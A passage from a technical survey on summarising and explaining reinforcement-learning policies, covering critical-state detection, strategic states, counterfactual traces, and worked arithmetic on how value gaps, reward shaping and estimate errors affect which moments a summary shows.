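However, a model of this kind can pick out events that do not depend on the agent's choice at that moment. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated robot tries to run past another robot that is blocking its way. Guo and colleagues studied a blocker trained to confuse the runner by falling over. In a game that the runner lost, EDGE gave the most weight to the steps in which the blocker fell. When the researchers hid the blocker from the runner at such steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points.

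Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, do without the actions as well. Their return predictor, G, estimates the total reward from the frames of a video. A second network, the detector, gives each frame a score between 0 and 1. Multiplying each frame by its score leaves high-scoring frames visible and fades out the others. The detector learns by minimising

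λₛ error(G(s ∘ m), y) + λᵣ Σ mₜ − λᵥ error(G(s ∘ (1 − m)), y),

where s is the video, m is the list of scores, ∘ means multiplying frame by frame, y is the actual reward, and the three λs are weights.

The first term is small if the visible frames are enough to predict the reward. On its own, it would allow the detector to keep the whole video. The second term, the compactness loss, penalizes every frame the detector keeps, but this can make it discard useful frames. The third term uses the opposite mask, which shows only the discarded frames. This term is subtracted, so the total loss is lower when predictions from those frames are poor, which discourages the detector from discarding useful information.

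Liu and colleagues tested the detector in a grid world with six rooms and a corridor, where the agent had to find a key, open a locked door and reach a ball. They labelled the critical moments themselves and compared their labels with the detector's choices using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected frames that were critical with the share of critical frames that were selected. The F1 score was 80 percent with all three terms, 76 percent without the compactness loss and 69 percent with only the first term. Without the third term, training was unstable, and in the example they show, the detector rated every frame as uncritical.

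The detector also captured how one event depended on another. On a scale of 0 to 100, frames just before or after the agent opened a door scored an average of 67 when the agent didn't have the key and 81 when it did. Opening the locked door scored 88. Ordinary frames scored 54, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

Liu and colleagues train the predictor on complete videos but rely on it to work on partly erased ones too. No one can check its predictions for the erased videos against a real result, because the agent never played such a game. If missing frames make those predictions wrong, the detector may learn from the errors.

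These methods can also explain things other than reward. Liu and colleagues also trained their predictor to identify which of two policies had produced a video. Both policies reached the ball, but one always entered the wrong room after picking up the key, and the detector gave its highest scores to the frames inside that room. Saulières describes History eXplanation based on Predicates, a method that finds the actions that contributed most to a chosen condition at the end of a run. The condition can be success, failure or some other feature of the environment.

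### Strategic states

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* selects "strategic states", which serve as intermediate goals on the way to the agent's final goal. The method groups states by how the policy moves between them, then picks the states in each group that many of the policy's likely routes pass through. It does not use Q-values or rewards to select them, although the policy's routes reflect the rewards it learned from.

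The first step treats every state as a point on a map. The distance from s to s′ is −log f(s, s′), where f(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step under the policy. Adding these distances corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest route is also the most likely one. For example, two steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of 0.81 and a total length of 0.21, shorter than a single step with a probability of 0.5 and a length of 0.69.

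The method then divides the states into groups, called meta-states. For a state s and a meta-state Φ, the out-path count C(s, Φ) is the number of most likely routes that start at another state in Φ, end outside Φ and pass through s. The grouping minimises

Σ_Φ Σ_{s∈Φ} [(s − c_Φ)² − ηC(s, Φ)].

In this formula, s is a list of coordinates calculated from the policy's routes, so that states with likely routes between them tend to be close together. c_Φ is the average of the coordinates in the group. The first term keeps each group compact, and the second favours putting a state in a group if many routes out of the group pass through it. η (here a constant, not expected reward) sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm starts with random groups and reassigns states until the total stops improving.

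Within each meta-state, the algorithm chooses strategic states g₁, …, gₘ to maximise

Σᵢ C(gᵢ, Φ) − λ Σ_{i<j} max(γ(gᵢ, gⱼ), γ(gⱼ, gᵢ)),

where γ(g, g′) is the probability of the most likely route from g to g′, not the discount factor. The first sum favours states on many routes out of the group, and the second penalises pairs that the policy easily moves between. The meta-state that contains the final goal has that goal as its only strategic state.

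The algorithm is greedy, so at each step it adds the state that increases the total most. Suppose a room has an east door with a count of 60, a square in front of that door with a count of 55, and a north door with a count of 30. Let γ be 0.9 between the east door and the square, and 0.1 for the other two pairs, and let λ be 50. The algorithm picks the east door first. The square would then add 55 − 45 = 10 and the north door would add 30 − 5 = 25, so the algorithm picks the north door second. After that, the square would add only 55 − 45 − 5 = 5.

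The square's contribution falls from 55 to 10 to 5 because each newly chosen state can only add penalties. This property, called submodularity, means that a state adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it. The greedy algorithm can stop once no remaining state adds enough, because none will add more later.

Submodularity alone does not guarantee that the greedy choice is close to the best one. A classical theorem guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible total for a given number of states if the objective is submodular, the empty set scores zero, and adding a state never lowers the total. The objective for strategic states can violate the last condition. If λ were 60 in the example, adding the square as a third state would lower the total by 5. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* proves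 submodularity but does not state an approximation guarantee.

The researchers applied the method to Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid where the agent must reach a goal in one corner. With four meta-states, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doorways. In the two rooms next to the goal's room, the algorithm first chose the door leading straight to the goal. Earlier research had identified similar bottlenecks by sampling random routes through an environment. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes these from strategic states, which depend on the policy's own routes. Two agents in the same environment can therefore have different strategic states if they prefer different doors.

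The number of meta-states is partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers chose it so that the groups made sense to people. Most games have too many states to map completely, so for these the method considers only states within a few moves of a chosen starting position. In a game where the agent had to collect a key and unlock a door, the limit was six moves, and the strategic states included facing the key and picking it up. The result describes where the policy is heading from one position, so a summary of the whole policy would need many starting positions and a way to choose them.

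### A doorway with a small value gap

A state can be central to the agent's route even if a wrong move there does little harm. For example, suppose two rooms of three by three squares are joined by a one-square doorway in the middle of their shared wall. The agent starts in the left room and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal on the far side of the right room, directly opposite the doorway. A pit in the bottom left corner of the left room ends the game with no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. It takes the shortest safe route to the goal, apart from random moves that are rare enough to ignore when calculating values.

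Suppose the left room and the doorway form one meta-state. Every route from the eight safe squares of the left room to the nine squares of the right room passes through the doorway, so the doorway's out-path count is 8 × 9 = 72. The square in front of the doorway has a count of 7 × 9 = 63, because routes that start there are excluded. The square beside the pit on the bottom wall has a count of 0, because no other square's most likely route to the doorway passes through it.

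From the doorway, the agent can reach the goal on its third move, which is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Stepping back into the left room delays it by two moves and lowers the value to 6.6, so the value gap is 1.5. Beside the pit, the best move is worth 5.9 and the worst is worth 0. The last column of the table shows the average drop in value when the agent's move is replaced with one of the other three, which is roughly what StateMask responds to.

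| Square | Out-path count | Value gap | Cost of a random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 72 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| In front of the doorway | 63 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Beside the pit | 0 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

The square beside the pit ranks first by value gap and by the reward lost when a random action replaces the agent's choice, while the doorway ranks first by out-path count. A clip chosen by value gap would show the agent avoiding the pit but might not show where it was going. A picture of the doorway would show only which way the agent leaves the room.

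The doorway has a small value gap only because the agent can turn round and try again. If the door locked permanently whenever the agent stepped back, that move would be worth 0. The doorway's value gap would then rise to 8.1, and it would rank first by both value gap and out-path count.

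## Following the policy forward from a chosen state

A single state, such as the doorway, can't show what the agent's decision leads to, so a method has to extend it into a trace. It can cut a segment from a recording, or set a simulator to that state and run the policy from there, which produces a rollout. Using a recording requires no simulator and includes the moments before the state. Rollouts can start from states the agent has never visited, be repeated from the same state, or begin with an action the agent would not have chosen.

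### How much to show before and after

Only 10 of the 40 states in an original HIGHLIGHTS clip follow the important one, so viewers mostly watch the lead-up. Later researchers divided the time more evenly. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clips with equal numbers of steps before and after the chosen state. Half the states in Amitai and Amir's clips follow the chosen one, 5 of 10 in Frogger and 10 of 20 in the driving simulator. *From Actions to Words* compared written summaries with a HIGHLIGHTS version that had 20 clips and a context length of only 5.

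The lead-up helps viewers understand the situation, but the consequences come afterwards, and some take longer than ten steps. A value gap includes reward that arrives after the clip has ended. If an agent earned the same reward at every step, the share of a state's value from beyond the tenth step would be γ¹⁰, which is 35 percent for γ = 0.9, 60 percent for 0.95 and 90 percent for 0.99. One of Amir and Amir's examples of an important decision is whether to leave a motorway, because missing the exit can cause a long delay. A short clip would show the car passing the exit but end long before the delay.

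A short trace can also make two similar choices look very different. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These values are consistent with the drone reaching the chest on its fifth move, or collecting four coins on its second to fifth moves. A trace that stopped after four moves would show three coins collected on one path and nothing on the other.

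Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* that the longer a trace is, the more its ending depends on later states rather than on the decision it is meant to explain. Viewers may also lose track of which decision that is. *Interestingness Elements* reports this problem in fast-moving tasks and addresses it by fading each clip in and out around the important moment.

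### When the policy or the environment is random

In Amir and Amir's version of Pac-Man, each ghost chases the player with 80 percent probability and otherwise moves at random. A recorded escape may therefore be due more to a ghost's random turn than to the agent's skill.

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) suggests two ways to simulate a random environment. One is to follow the most probable transition at each step, which gives a single trace. The other is to build a Markov chain, which records how likely each possible next state is. A single trace is easier to watch, but it may be unusual even though each of its steps is likely. Suppose a ghost has an 80 percent chance of chasing at each step, independent of its earlier choices. In the most probable trace it chases ten times in a row, which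 happens only about 11 percent of the time. An accident with a 5 percent chance at each step would never appear in that trace, although the chance of at least one in ten steps is 40 percent.

Randomness causes more trouble when a viewer compares two traces. If the runner turns left in one and right in the other, and the pursuer also happens to behave differently, the viewer can't tell which change affected the outcome. One remedy is to keep the luck the same in both. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same random influences. They use the predictions to train agents, but separating action from luck in this way would also help a viewer. If two outcomes are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10, their difference has a standard deviation of 14. If shared luck gives the outcomes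 a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 4.5. *WhatIf* (2026) cautions that an earlier method of this kind, which infers the random influences from a recorded trace, relies on a correct causal simulator.

### Simulating a user's alternative

Van der Waa and colleagues let the user propose the alternative. In their example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method answers as follows:

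1. It learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, unless one already exists.
2. It turns the question into a set of Q-values, Q_I, that favour the user's actions, and adds them to the agent's own: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). Here Q_t holds the agent's learned values and Q_f defines the alternative policy.
3. It simulates both policies from the same state for n steps.
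4. It translates the results into terms people understand, such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest", using classifiers trained for the purpose.
5. It reports the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the alternative, or those that occur under only one of the two.

If the agent's Q-values are 12 for up and 10 for right, Q_I has to add more than 2 to the value of right for the alternative policy to choose it. The extra reward that produces Q_I shrinks with the distance d from the starting state, as e^(−(d/σ)²). It falls to 37 percent of full strength at σ and 2 percent at 2σ. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps, by which point the alternative policy has returned to the agent's usual preferences.

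The alternative policy can depart from the user's plan if another action brings more reward in the long run. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this an advantage because the simulation still reflects how the agent chooses actions. But the user therefore sees what the agent would do if it favoured the plan, which may differ from the plan itself. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes more literal alternatives, in which a user can hold a chosen action for a set period or replace the whole policy with a simple rule, such as a controller that switches between two settings.

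### Changing one action

COViz, the method of Amitai and colleagues, needs no question from the user. It changes one action and then lets the policy continue. They applied it to 200 simulated drives on a motorway:

1. At each state, the algorithm looks up the agent's preferred action and its second-best action.
2. It forces the second-best action, lets the agent follow its policy afterwards, and records the seven states that follow the original one.
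3. It returns the simulator to the original state, takes the preferred action and moves on to the next state.
4. When the drives are over, it pairs each counterfactual trace with what the agent actually did over the same seven steps.

The viewer sees both traces in one video. A red rectangle starts around the agent's car and moves away from it as the paths separate. Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative, but the algorithm also accepts the worst action or one the user picks.

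An 80-step drive produces 80 pairs of traces, so the pairs are ranked by importance to choose which ones to include in a summary. A pair's importance is the difference in value between the last states of its two traces. Amitai and Amir use the same measure for disagreements, but here a single agent estimates both values. The summary keeps the four highest-ranked pairs, provided that no two traces share more than five states.

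Amitai and colleagues first chose states by their value gap, but the two traces came out almost identical because the agents had a strong incentive to get back on course and undid the forced action at once. This won't happen in every environment, because some mistakes are irreversible. But on a motorway a single odd action is often harmless or easy to correct, and Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

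Clifford F and colleagues also change one action at a time, but at every state of a single recorded trace. They forbid the original action, make the agent choose another, and let it continue. They then compare the length and total reward of the new traces with those of the original. In Acrobot, every alternative to the trace that V-Goal selected took longer to finish. Several alternatives to the trace with the largest average value gap were shorter, so the agent could have done better on that trace.

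They conclude that the V-Goal trace was better than the alternatives, but part of the difference could come from having chosen it for its good outcome. If the policy or environment is random, the best of several runs was probably lucky, and new runs will tend to look worse even if the forced action makes no difference.

### Splitting up where two agents disagree

DISAGREEMENTS, Amitai and Amir's algorithm, compares two agents by finding states where they would act differently. Both always take the action with their highest Q-value, so chance plays no part in their choices. One of them leads:

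1. At each state the leader reaches, the algorithm checks which action the other agent would take.
2. If both would do the same, the leader carries on.
3. If they differ, the other agent takes control for a few steps, and the algorithm records where it goes.
4. The simulator then returns to the disagreement, and the leader takes its own action.
5. After ten games, the agents swap roles and the process starts again.

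They swap because the leader determines which situations come up. If a cautious driver leads, the agents may never get close enough to another car to disagree about how to overtake it.

The algorithm ranks the pairs by the difference in value between their last states, and the summary contains the five highest-ranked pairs that remain after exclusions. The summary cannot include two traces that start or end in the same state, or a pair in which both agents pass through the same state just before the end. Two traces also cannot share more than three states in Frogger or five in the driving simulator.

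### One recorded trace and three possible counterfactuals

A small example shows how much a counterfactual trace depends on what the policy does after the forced action. An agent at a junction can reach a goal worth 10 in four moves through the upper corridor or in five through the lower one. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent always takes the upper corridor, so the recorded trace shows it reaching the goal on the fourth move. For the counterfactual trace, the simulator forces the agent into the lower corridor and then lets it follow its policy.

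The recorded trace doesn't show how the agent behaves in the lower corridor. The agent might turn back, continue to the goal, or walk into a pit on its third move.

| Trace | Goal reached | Discounted reward from the junction | Value after three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded: upper corridor | Move 4 | 7.29 | 10 |
| Forced down, then turns back | Move 6 | 5.90 | 8.1 |
| Forced down, then continues | Move 5 | 6.56 | 9 |
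| Forced down, then falls into the pit | Never | 0 | 0 |

With traces of three moves, the importance of the pair is 1.9 if the agent turns back, 1 if it continues and 10 if it falls. The third pair would therefore rank far above the others, even though an agent that can follow the lower corridor loses only 0.73 by taking it. The remaining 6.56 comes from this agent's mistakes after the forced action. A viewer could easily misread the ranking and conclude that the corridor itself is a terrible choice.

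The importance of a pair also depends on the trace length. After two moves, the agent hasn't yet reached the pit. If it wrongly expects to get through the lower corridor, its estimates are 9 for the recorded trace and 8.1 for the counterfactual one, so the importance is only 0.9. After four moves, the recorded trace has reached the goal and has a value of 0 because no reward remains. An agent still on its way through the lower corridor is one move from the goal and has a value of 10. The importance is then 10, although the two routes are almost equally good, because the measure leaves out reward collected during the trace. Adding that reward to the discounted value of the last state would give the correct difference of 0.73.

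### Why a forced action can look worse than it is

A counterfactual trace samples Q^π(s, a), the reward that follows action a if policy π then takes over. Whether the action itself was a mistake depends on Q*(s, a), the reward that follows if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. In the version with the pit, Q^π is 0 and Q* is 6.56. The two can differ this much because a forced action may take the agent somewhere it has rarely been.

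Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between states an agent meets when it follows its policy, states it could reach but normally doesn't, and states that are valid in the game but unreachable from the usual start. One of their proposed tests lets the agent play normally, makes it take a few random actions, and then returns control to the policy. This procedure is much like the one in COViz, but its purpose is to evaluate the policy.

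Their experiments used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player fills in the lines of a grid. In one example, they filled in a single line before play began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell by about 90%. The result shows how badly a policy can fail after a small change that should make its task easier. It doesn't measure the effect of a forced action, because the agent could never have encountered that exact state in training.

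*Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation for such failures. A policy trained only on the states along its best route may learn to rely on incidental features, such as the background colour, and can then fail in other states where the right action is the same.

DISAGREEMENTS has the same problem, because the agent that takes over starts from a state the leader reached. A poor result may show that this agent can't handle the leader's situation, even if the action it chose in that state was sensible.

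One way to separate the two explanations is to have a different agent, trained to play from the state after the forced action, finish the trace. Witty and colleagues trained benchmark agents on their altered games for a similar reason, since a low score might only mean that the new situation was hard. If the second agent does well, the forced action was reasonable and the original policy handled the consequences badly. Someone judging the agent's decision needs this comparison, but someone who wants to know what would happen if wind pushed the drone off course needs to see what the original policy would do, including its mistakes.

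### Guiding the agent to unfamiliar states

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, look for these weaknesses deliberately. They want to help people predict how an agent will behave once it leaves the conditions it trained in. Their example is a grid of four rooms with an agent that has always started in the top-left one. Its recorded traces all follow much the same route to the goal. No method of choosing among them can show what it does in a room it never enters. Frost and colleagues therefore create new traces:

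1. They run the agent in its training environment and pause it at a random state.
2. A second policy, the explorer, takes control for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent somewhere it doesn't usually go.
3. The agent regains control and follows its own policy until the episode ends.
4. Viewers watch what it does from the moment it regains control.

The explorer uses only legal moves, so the agent always starts in a state it could reach. Placing the agent directly in a random state would be simpler, but that state might be unreachable. If nobody knows where the agent will start once deployed, Frost and colleagues assume that all reachable states are equally likely and have the explorer cover them evenly. They could program such an explorer by hand for their small grid. In a larger environment, it would have to learn, and the summary would miss any region the explorer failed to find.

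Frost and colleagues expect the method to help when the agent will start in a different but reachable place. It should also help if the environment's rules change in a few spots that throw the agent off course, because viewers will have seen how it behaves from the states where it ends up. It is unlikely to help if the rules change everywhere or if the agent starts somewhere it could not have reached in training, unless the agent barely registers the change, as with a missing piece of wall. In their user study, the new traces improved people's answers on one of two tasks.

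### Retrieving similar moments from the past

Forced actions and guided exploration require a simulator. Towers shows possible futures using only a memory of the agent's past play. The memory holds 60,000 screens from Atari games and the action taken at each. A program converts every screen into a short list of numbers based on the activity inside the agent's network. For a new decision, the program finds the most similar screen in memory and plays back the 50 steps that followed it. It then excludes everything within 50 steps of that match and searches again, so the viewer sees two different five-second videos.

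The agent chose every action in the videos, so none of them shows the effects of a forced move. But they show what followed a similar past situation, which may differ from the current one in a detail that matters. The search also returns the closest match even when nothing in memory is close. Two videos can show that more than one future is possible, but not how likely each is.

Towers also tried traces of variable length. This version divides the agent's past play into skills, such as moving left to hit the ball, and shows an example of the skill the agent is currently using. Each trace should therefore be as long as the behaviour it shows, but the skills the program identified lasted anywhere from one action to several hundred, so Towers had to limit the length of the videos.

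Twenty-six student volunteers rated the explanations on a five-point scale for understanding, detail, satisfaction and how well they could predict the agent's next action. The retrieved videos averaged 3.5, the skill videos 3.3 and two kinds of saliency map 2.5. Skill videos with a written description averaged 4.0. Towers acknowledges that these ratings measure people's preferences, not whether they understood the agent.

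In a later study, 100 people had to work out which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. They were right 53 percent of the time with retrieved videos, 29 percent when told only the agent's next action, and 23 percent with a saliency map. Guessing would give 25 percent. Even with the videos, they mistook the agent trained to eat dots for the one that hunted power pellets and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The two goals produce similar behaviour much of the time, and one participant complained that the videos were too short to judge the goal accurately.

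## What the definitions imply about what a summary shows and misses

Some of what a policy summary shows and misses can be deduced by arithmetic from how an algorithm selects its contents. These deductions hold for any agent that meets their assumptions, but only experiments can show how much they matter for real agents and viewers.

### Rare failures

Suppose an agent fails in a particular way in 1 percent of its episodes. The chance that n independent simulations include at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 39 percent for the 50 games from which Amir and Amir built their summaries, 87 percent for the 200 drives COViz used, and about 10 percent for the ten games Amitai and Amir ran with each agent in the lead.

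| Simulations | Failure in 1% of episodes | Failure in 0.1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

It takes about 3/p simulations to have a 95 percent chance of recording a failure that occurs with probability p in each simulation. Running that many may be practical in a video game but not with a real robot. The formula also assumes that the simulations vary as much as real use does. If every run starts in the same place and the policy hardly varies, 300 runs will reveal little more than one.

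A recorded failure appears in the summary only if it ranks among the k states with the largest value gaps. Suppose the summary shows five states, and one episode in ten contains an ordinary state with a larger gap than the failure. The failure is then shown only if fewer than five of these ordinary states turn up. In 50 simulations the chance of that is 43 percent, and the chance of recording the failure at all is 39 percent, so the viewer sees it with a probability of about 17 percent. In 300 simulations about 30 of these ordinary states turn up, and the failure has practically no chance of being shown. Running more simulations without lengthening the summary can therefore make a rare failure less likely to appear. If the failure has the largest gap of all, more simulations make it more likely to appear, because it is shown whenever it occurs. Five whole episodes drawn at random would include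 it 5 percent of the time, however many episodes the researchers had recorded.

A diversity rule such as the one in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helps a summary include a failure, because it compares the failure's gap only with that of the most similar state in the summary. But a runner about to be caught and a runner about to escape may be in almost the same state, and the rule then keeps only the one with the larger gap. The rule also gives some places in the summary to states with smaller gaps than those it leaves out.

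Guided exploration can reach failures that never occur from the usual starting states, but it requires building an explorer. Frost and colleagues suggest that someone who knows which states are likely after deployment could steer the explorer towards them. Without that knowledge, the share of failures among the new traces reflects where the explorer went and is weak evidence of how often the agent will fail in use.

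### Penalties the agent never incurs

A value gap depends on the worst action, which a competent agent never takes. In state A of the earlier example, the four actions were worth 10, 9, 9 and 8, so the gap was 2. If the designers add a penalty of 30 for taking the action worth 8 in that state, the agent's behaviour and the other three Q-values stay the same, because the agent never took that action. But the gap rises to 32, which moves state A ahead of state B, whose gap is 25, and changes the summary.

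The best-minus-average score of state A rises too, from 1 to 8.5, which also puts it ahead of B. Best minus second-best stays at 1 because the penalty applies to the action that was already the worst. A penalty on the second-best action can raise this score, but by no more than the difference between the second-best and third-best Q-values. In state A, where two actions are worth 9, that difference is 0.

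*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which changes to a reward function leave the set of best policies intact. Under the new rewards, the best actions in each state must still achieve that state's full value, and every other action must fall short of it, by any amount. A designer could therefore give every state with at least one inferior action any positive value gap, and so rank these states by gap in any order, without changing what the best policy does.

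This dependence is useful when the rewards match the viewer's concerns. If hitting a pedestrian carries a heavy penalty, near misses should rank among the most important states. A viewer with other priorities could use Q-values estimated for the same policy under a different reward function. This doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but it requires writing a second reward function and doing more computation.

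### Changing the scale of the rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how the value gap ranks one agent's states, but it can change which states are critical under the entropy measure. Suppose states A, B and C are each the last decision in a game, so their Q-values are the rewards, and maximum-entropy training uses α = 1. Their entropies are 1.16, 0.98 and 0.05, and only C is critical because its entropy is below the threshold of 0.1. If the designers multiply all rewards by ten and leave α at 1, the entropies of A and B fall to about 0.001, so all three states become critical. Multiplying α by ten as well would restore the original result, so anyone who compares entropies between agents has to know both the reward scale and α.

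### Reward shaping

Designers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. In potential-based reward shaping, they give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. They then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are best. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive number, any other change may do so unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

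The potential that the agent gains on entering a state is the potential it loses on leaving, so over a whole run everything cancels except the potential of the first state. Skalse and colleagues state the result for any policy, good or bad:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The potential of a state is subtracted from the value of every action in it. If the junction where the runner's two moves are worth 19 and 0 has a potential of 5, the moves become worth 14 and −5, and the gap is still 19. Best minus second-best and best minus average don't change either. The entropy of a maximum-entropy policy also stays the same, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the action probabilities.

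The cancellation requires a potential of zero in every state that ends an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no later step subtracts the potential of the last state. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), an episode of T steps leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T) uncancelled. If a designer gives the pit in the two-room example a potential of −20, the shaping adds a penalty of 0.9 × 20 = 18 for stepping into it. The value gap of the square beside the pit then rises from 5.9 to 23.9, even though the agent never steps into the pit.

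Even correct shaping affects measures that use the value of a state directly. V-Goal, the measure that Clifford F and colleagues prefer, multiplies the gap by |V(s)/V(s_final)|. Suppose state X has a gap of 8 and a value of 5, state Y has a gap of 5 and a value of 9, and the final state has a value of 10. X scores 4 and Y scores 4.5. If shaping gives Y and the final state a potential of 6 because they are nearer the goal, their values drop to 3 and 4. X then scores 10 and Y scores 3.75, so their order reverses. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five traces that V-Goal ranked highest averaged 207 points, compared with 117 for the five that the value gap alone ranked highest. A differently shaped reward function could change V-Goal's ranking of the same traces.

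COViz has a similar weakness because it compares the values of the states where two traces end. If those states have potentials of 0 and 6, shaping changes the difference between their values by 6. Comparing totals that include the reward collected along each trace solves this problem too, because shaping then shifts both totals by the same amount, the potential of the state where the traces split.

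Designers can also revise the potential while the agent is learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this still doesn't change the best policies. But the agent's estimates may take time to adjust. If a network has adjusted its Q-value for the usual action but not for one the agent rarely tries, the gap between them will be wrong until it has adjusted both.

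### Blind spots in the agent's estimates

A runner that fails to recognise a fatal move at a junction gives that state a low value gap. Amir and Amir suggest basing importance on the variance of the Q-values instead, but this has the same problem. If the runner expects 12 points from each of four moves, the variance and the gap are both 0, and any other measure of the differences between the Q-values would also miss the danger.

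Smaller errors can also put states in the wrong order. If each Q-value is wrong by at most ε, the value gap can be wrong by up to 2ε. Two states are then certain to be in the right order only if their estimated gaps differ by more than 4ε.

Random errors also make unimportant states look important. Suppose all actions in a state are equally good, but the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The true gap in value is 0, but the estimated gap averages about 21 with four actions and about 30 with nine, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates. An algorithm that keeps the five states with the largest gaps out of thousands will tend to pick ones where these errors are large.

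The estimates are likely to be worst where the agent has little experience. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) points out that most methods that learn from the current policy's behaviour implicitly give more weight to the states it visits often. The same reasoning applies to actions. Suppose an agent chooses at random among four moves 5 percent of the time and otherwise takes its favourite. In 1,000 visits to a state, it tries the favourite about 960 times and each of the others about 12 times. If it averages the results, and they vary equally for all moves, the typical error for each of the others is about nine times that for the favourite. The lowest Q-value in the value gap usually belongs to one of these rarely tried actions. A neural network may do better by learning from similar states, or worse if the similarity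 is misleading.

One remedy is to count how often the agent has tried each action in each state, as the framework in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* does. A summary could then leave out or label states whose gap is based on only a few attempts. These counts are easy to keep in a small grid world, but in a game where the same screen almost never appears twice, someone first has to decide which states to count together. A low count also doesn't show whether the agent wrongly neglects an action or learned to avoid it after a few disasters.

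Combining importance scores from several agents, as Amir and Amir propose, can reveal a danger that one of them has missed. If three agents each had an independent 30 percent chance of missing it, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. Agents that learned in the same way are likely to have the same gaps in their experience, so the benefit may be much smaller. It also depends on how the scores are combined. If one agent gives a fatal junction a gap of 19 and two others give it 2, the average is under 8. Taking the highest score would keep the 19 but also let one agent's random errors fill the summary.

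The scores also need a common scale. Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, but this method is sensitive to extreme values. If one agent's Q-values run from 0 to 100 and another's run from −900 to 100 because of a single heavy penalty, a difference of 50 points counts as 0.5 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second.

### Important moments and ordinary behaviour

A value gap doesn't reflect how often a situation occurs. If narrow escapes make up 1 percent of an agent's play but have the largest gaps, they can fill the entire summary. A viewer who takes the clips as typical will think the agent is always in danger and learn nothing about the other 99 percent. Milani and colleagues accept that extreme moments are useful where the stakes are high, but warn that in complex environments the clips may come from points so far apart in time that viewers can't make sense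 of them together.

Amitai and Amir encountered unrepresentative clips in their own experiments. They trained one driving agent to keep its distance from other cars, with no reward for using any particular lane, but every clip in its summary happened to show it in the bottom lane. They blame this for participants' poor answers to one question. In Frogger, people doubted the best agent because it seemed indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect that this impression came from just one of the five clips in its summary, which showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

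One could weight importance by frequency, but this can hide rare events with high importance. Suppose a car has one close call in every 100 trips, with a value gap of 50, and makes 200 small steering corrections on each trip, with a gap of 0.5 each. Multiplying each gap by the number of occurrences per trip gives 0.5 for the close call and 100 for the corrections. The weighted summary would show the corrections and leave out the close call. The unweighted summary would show the close call and leave out the corrections, even if poor steering loses the car more reward in the long run.

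A diverse summary shows more kinds of behaviour, but not in proportion to how often they occur. Amir and colleagues contrast a summary in which a rescue robot repeatedly escapes collapsing buildings with one that also shows it dealing with poor visibility, a fire and scattered victims. The second is more informative, but an operator who sees one clip of each situation still can't tell whether the robot meets a fire on every mission or once a year.

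*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* selects both frequently and infrequently visited states. In its user study, this mixture helped people judge an agent's general ability, while showing only good or only bad moments could mislead them. However, every clip of routine behaviour takes the place of a critical one.

Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't over- or underweight striking events. A caption could give this likelihood without taking a place in the summary. This would require a rule for deciding which moments count as the same situation, and enough simulations to estimate how often each one occurs. If an event occurs in one of 50 games, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.05 to 11 percent, so 50 games are too few to distinguish an event that happens once in 1,000 games from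 one that happens once in ten.

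## Faithfulness tests run by computer

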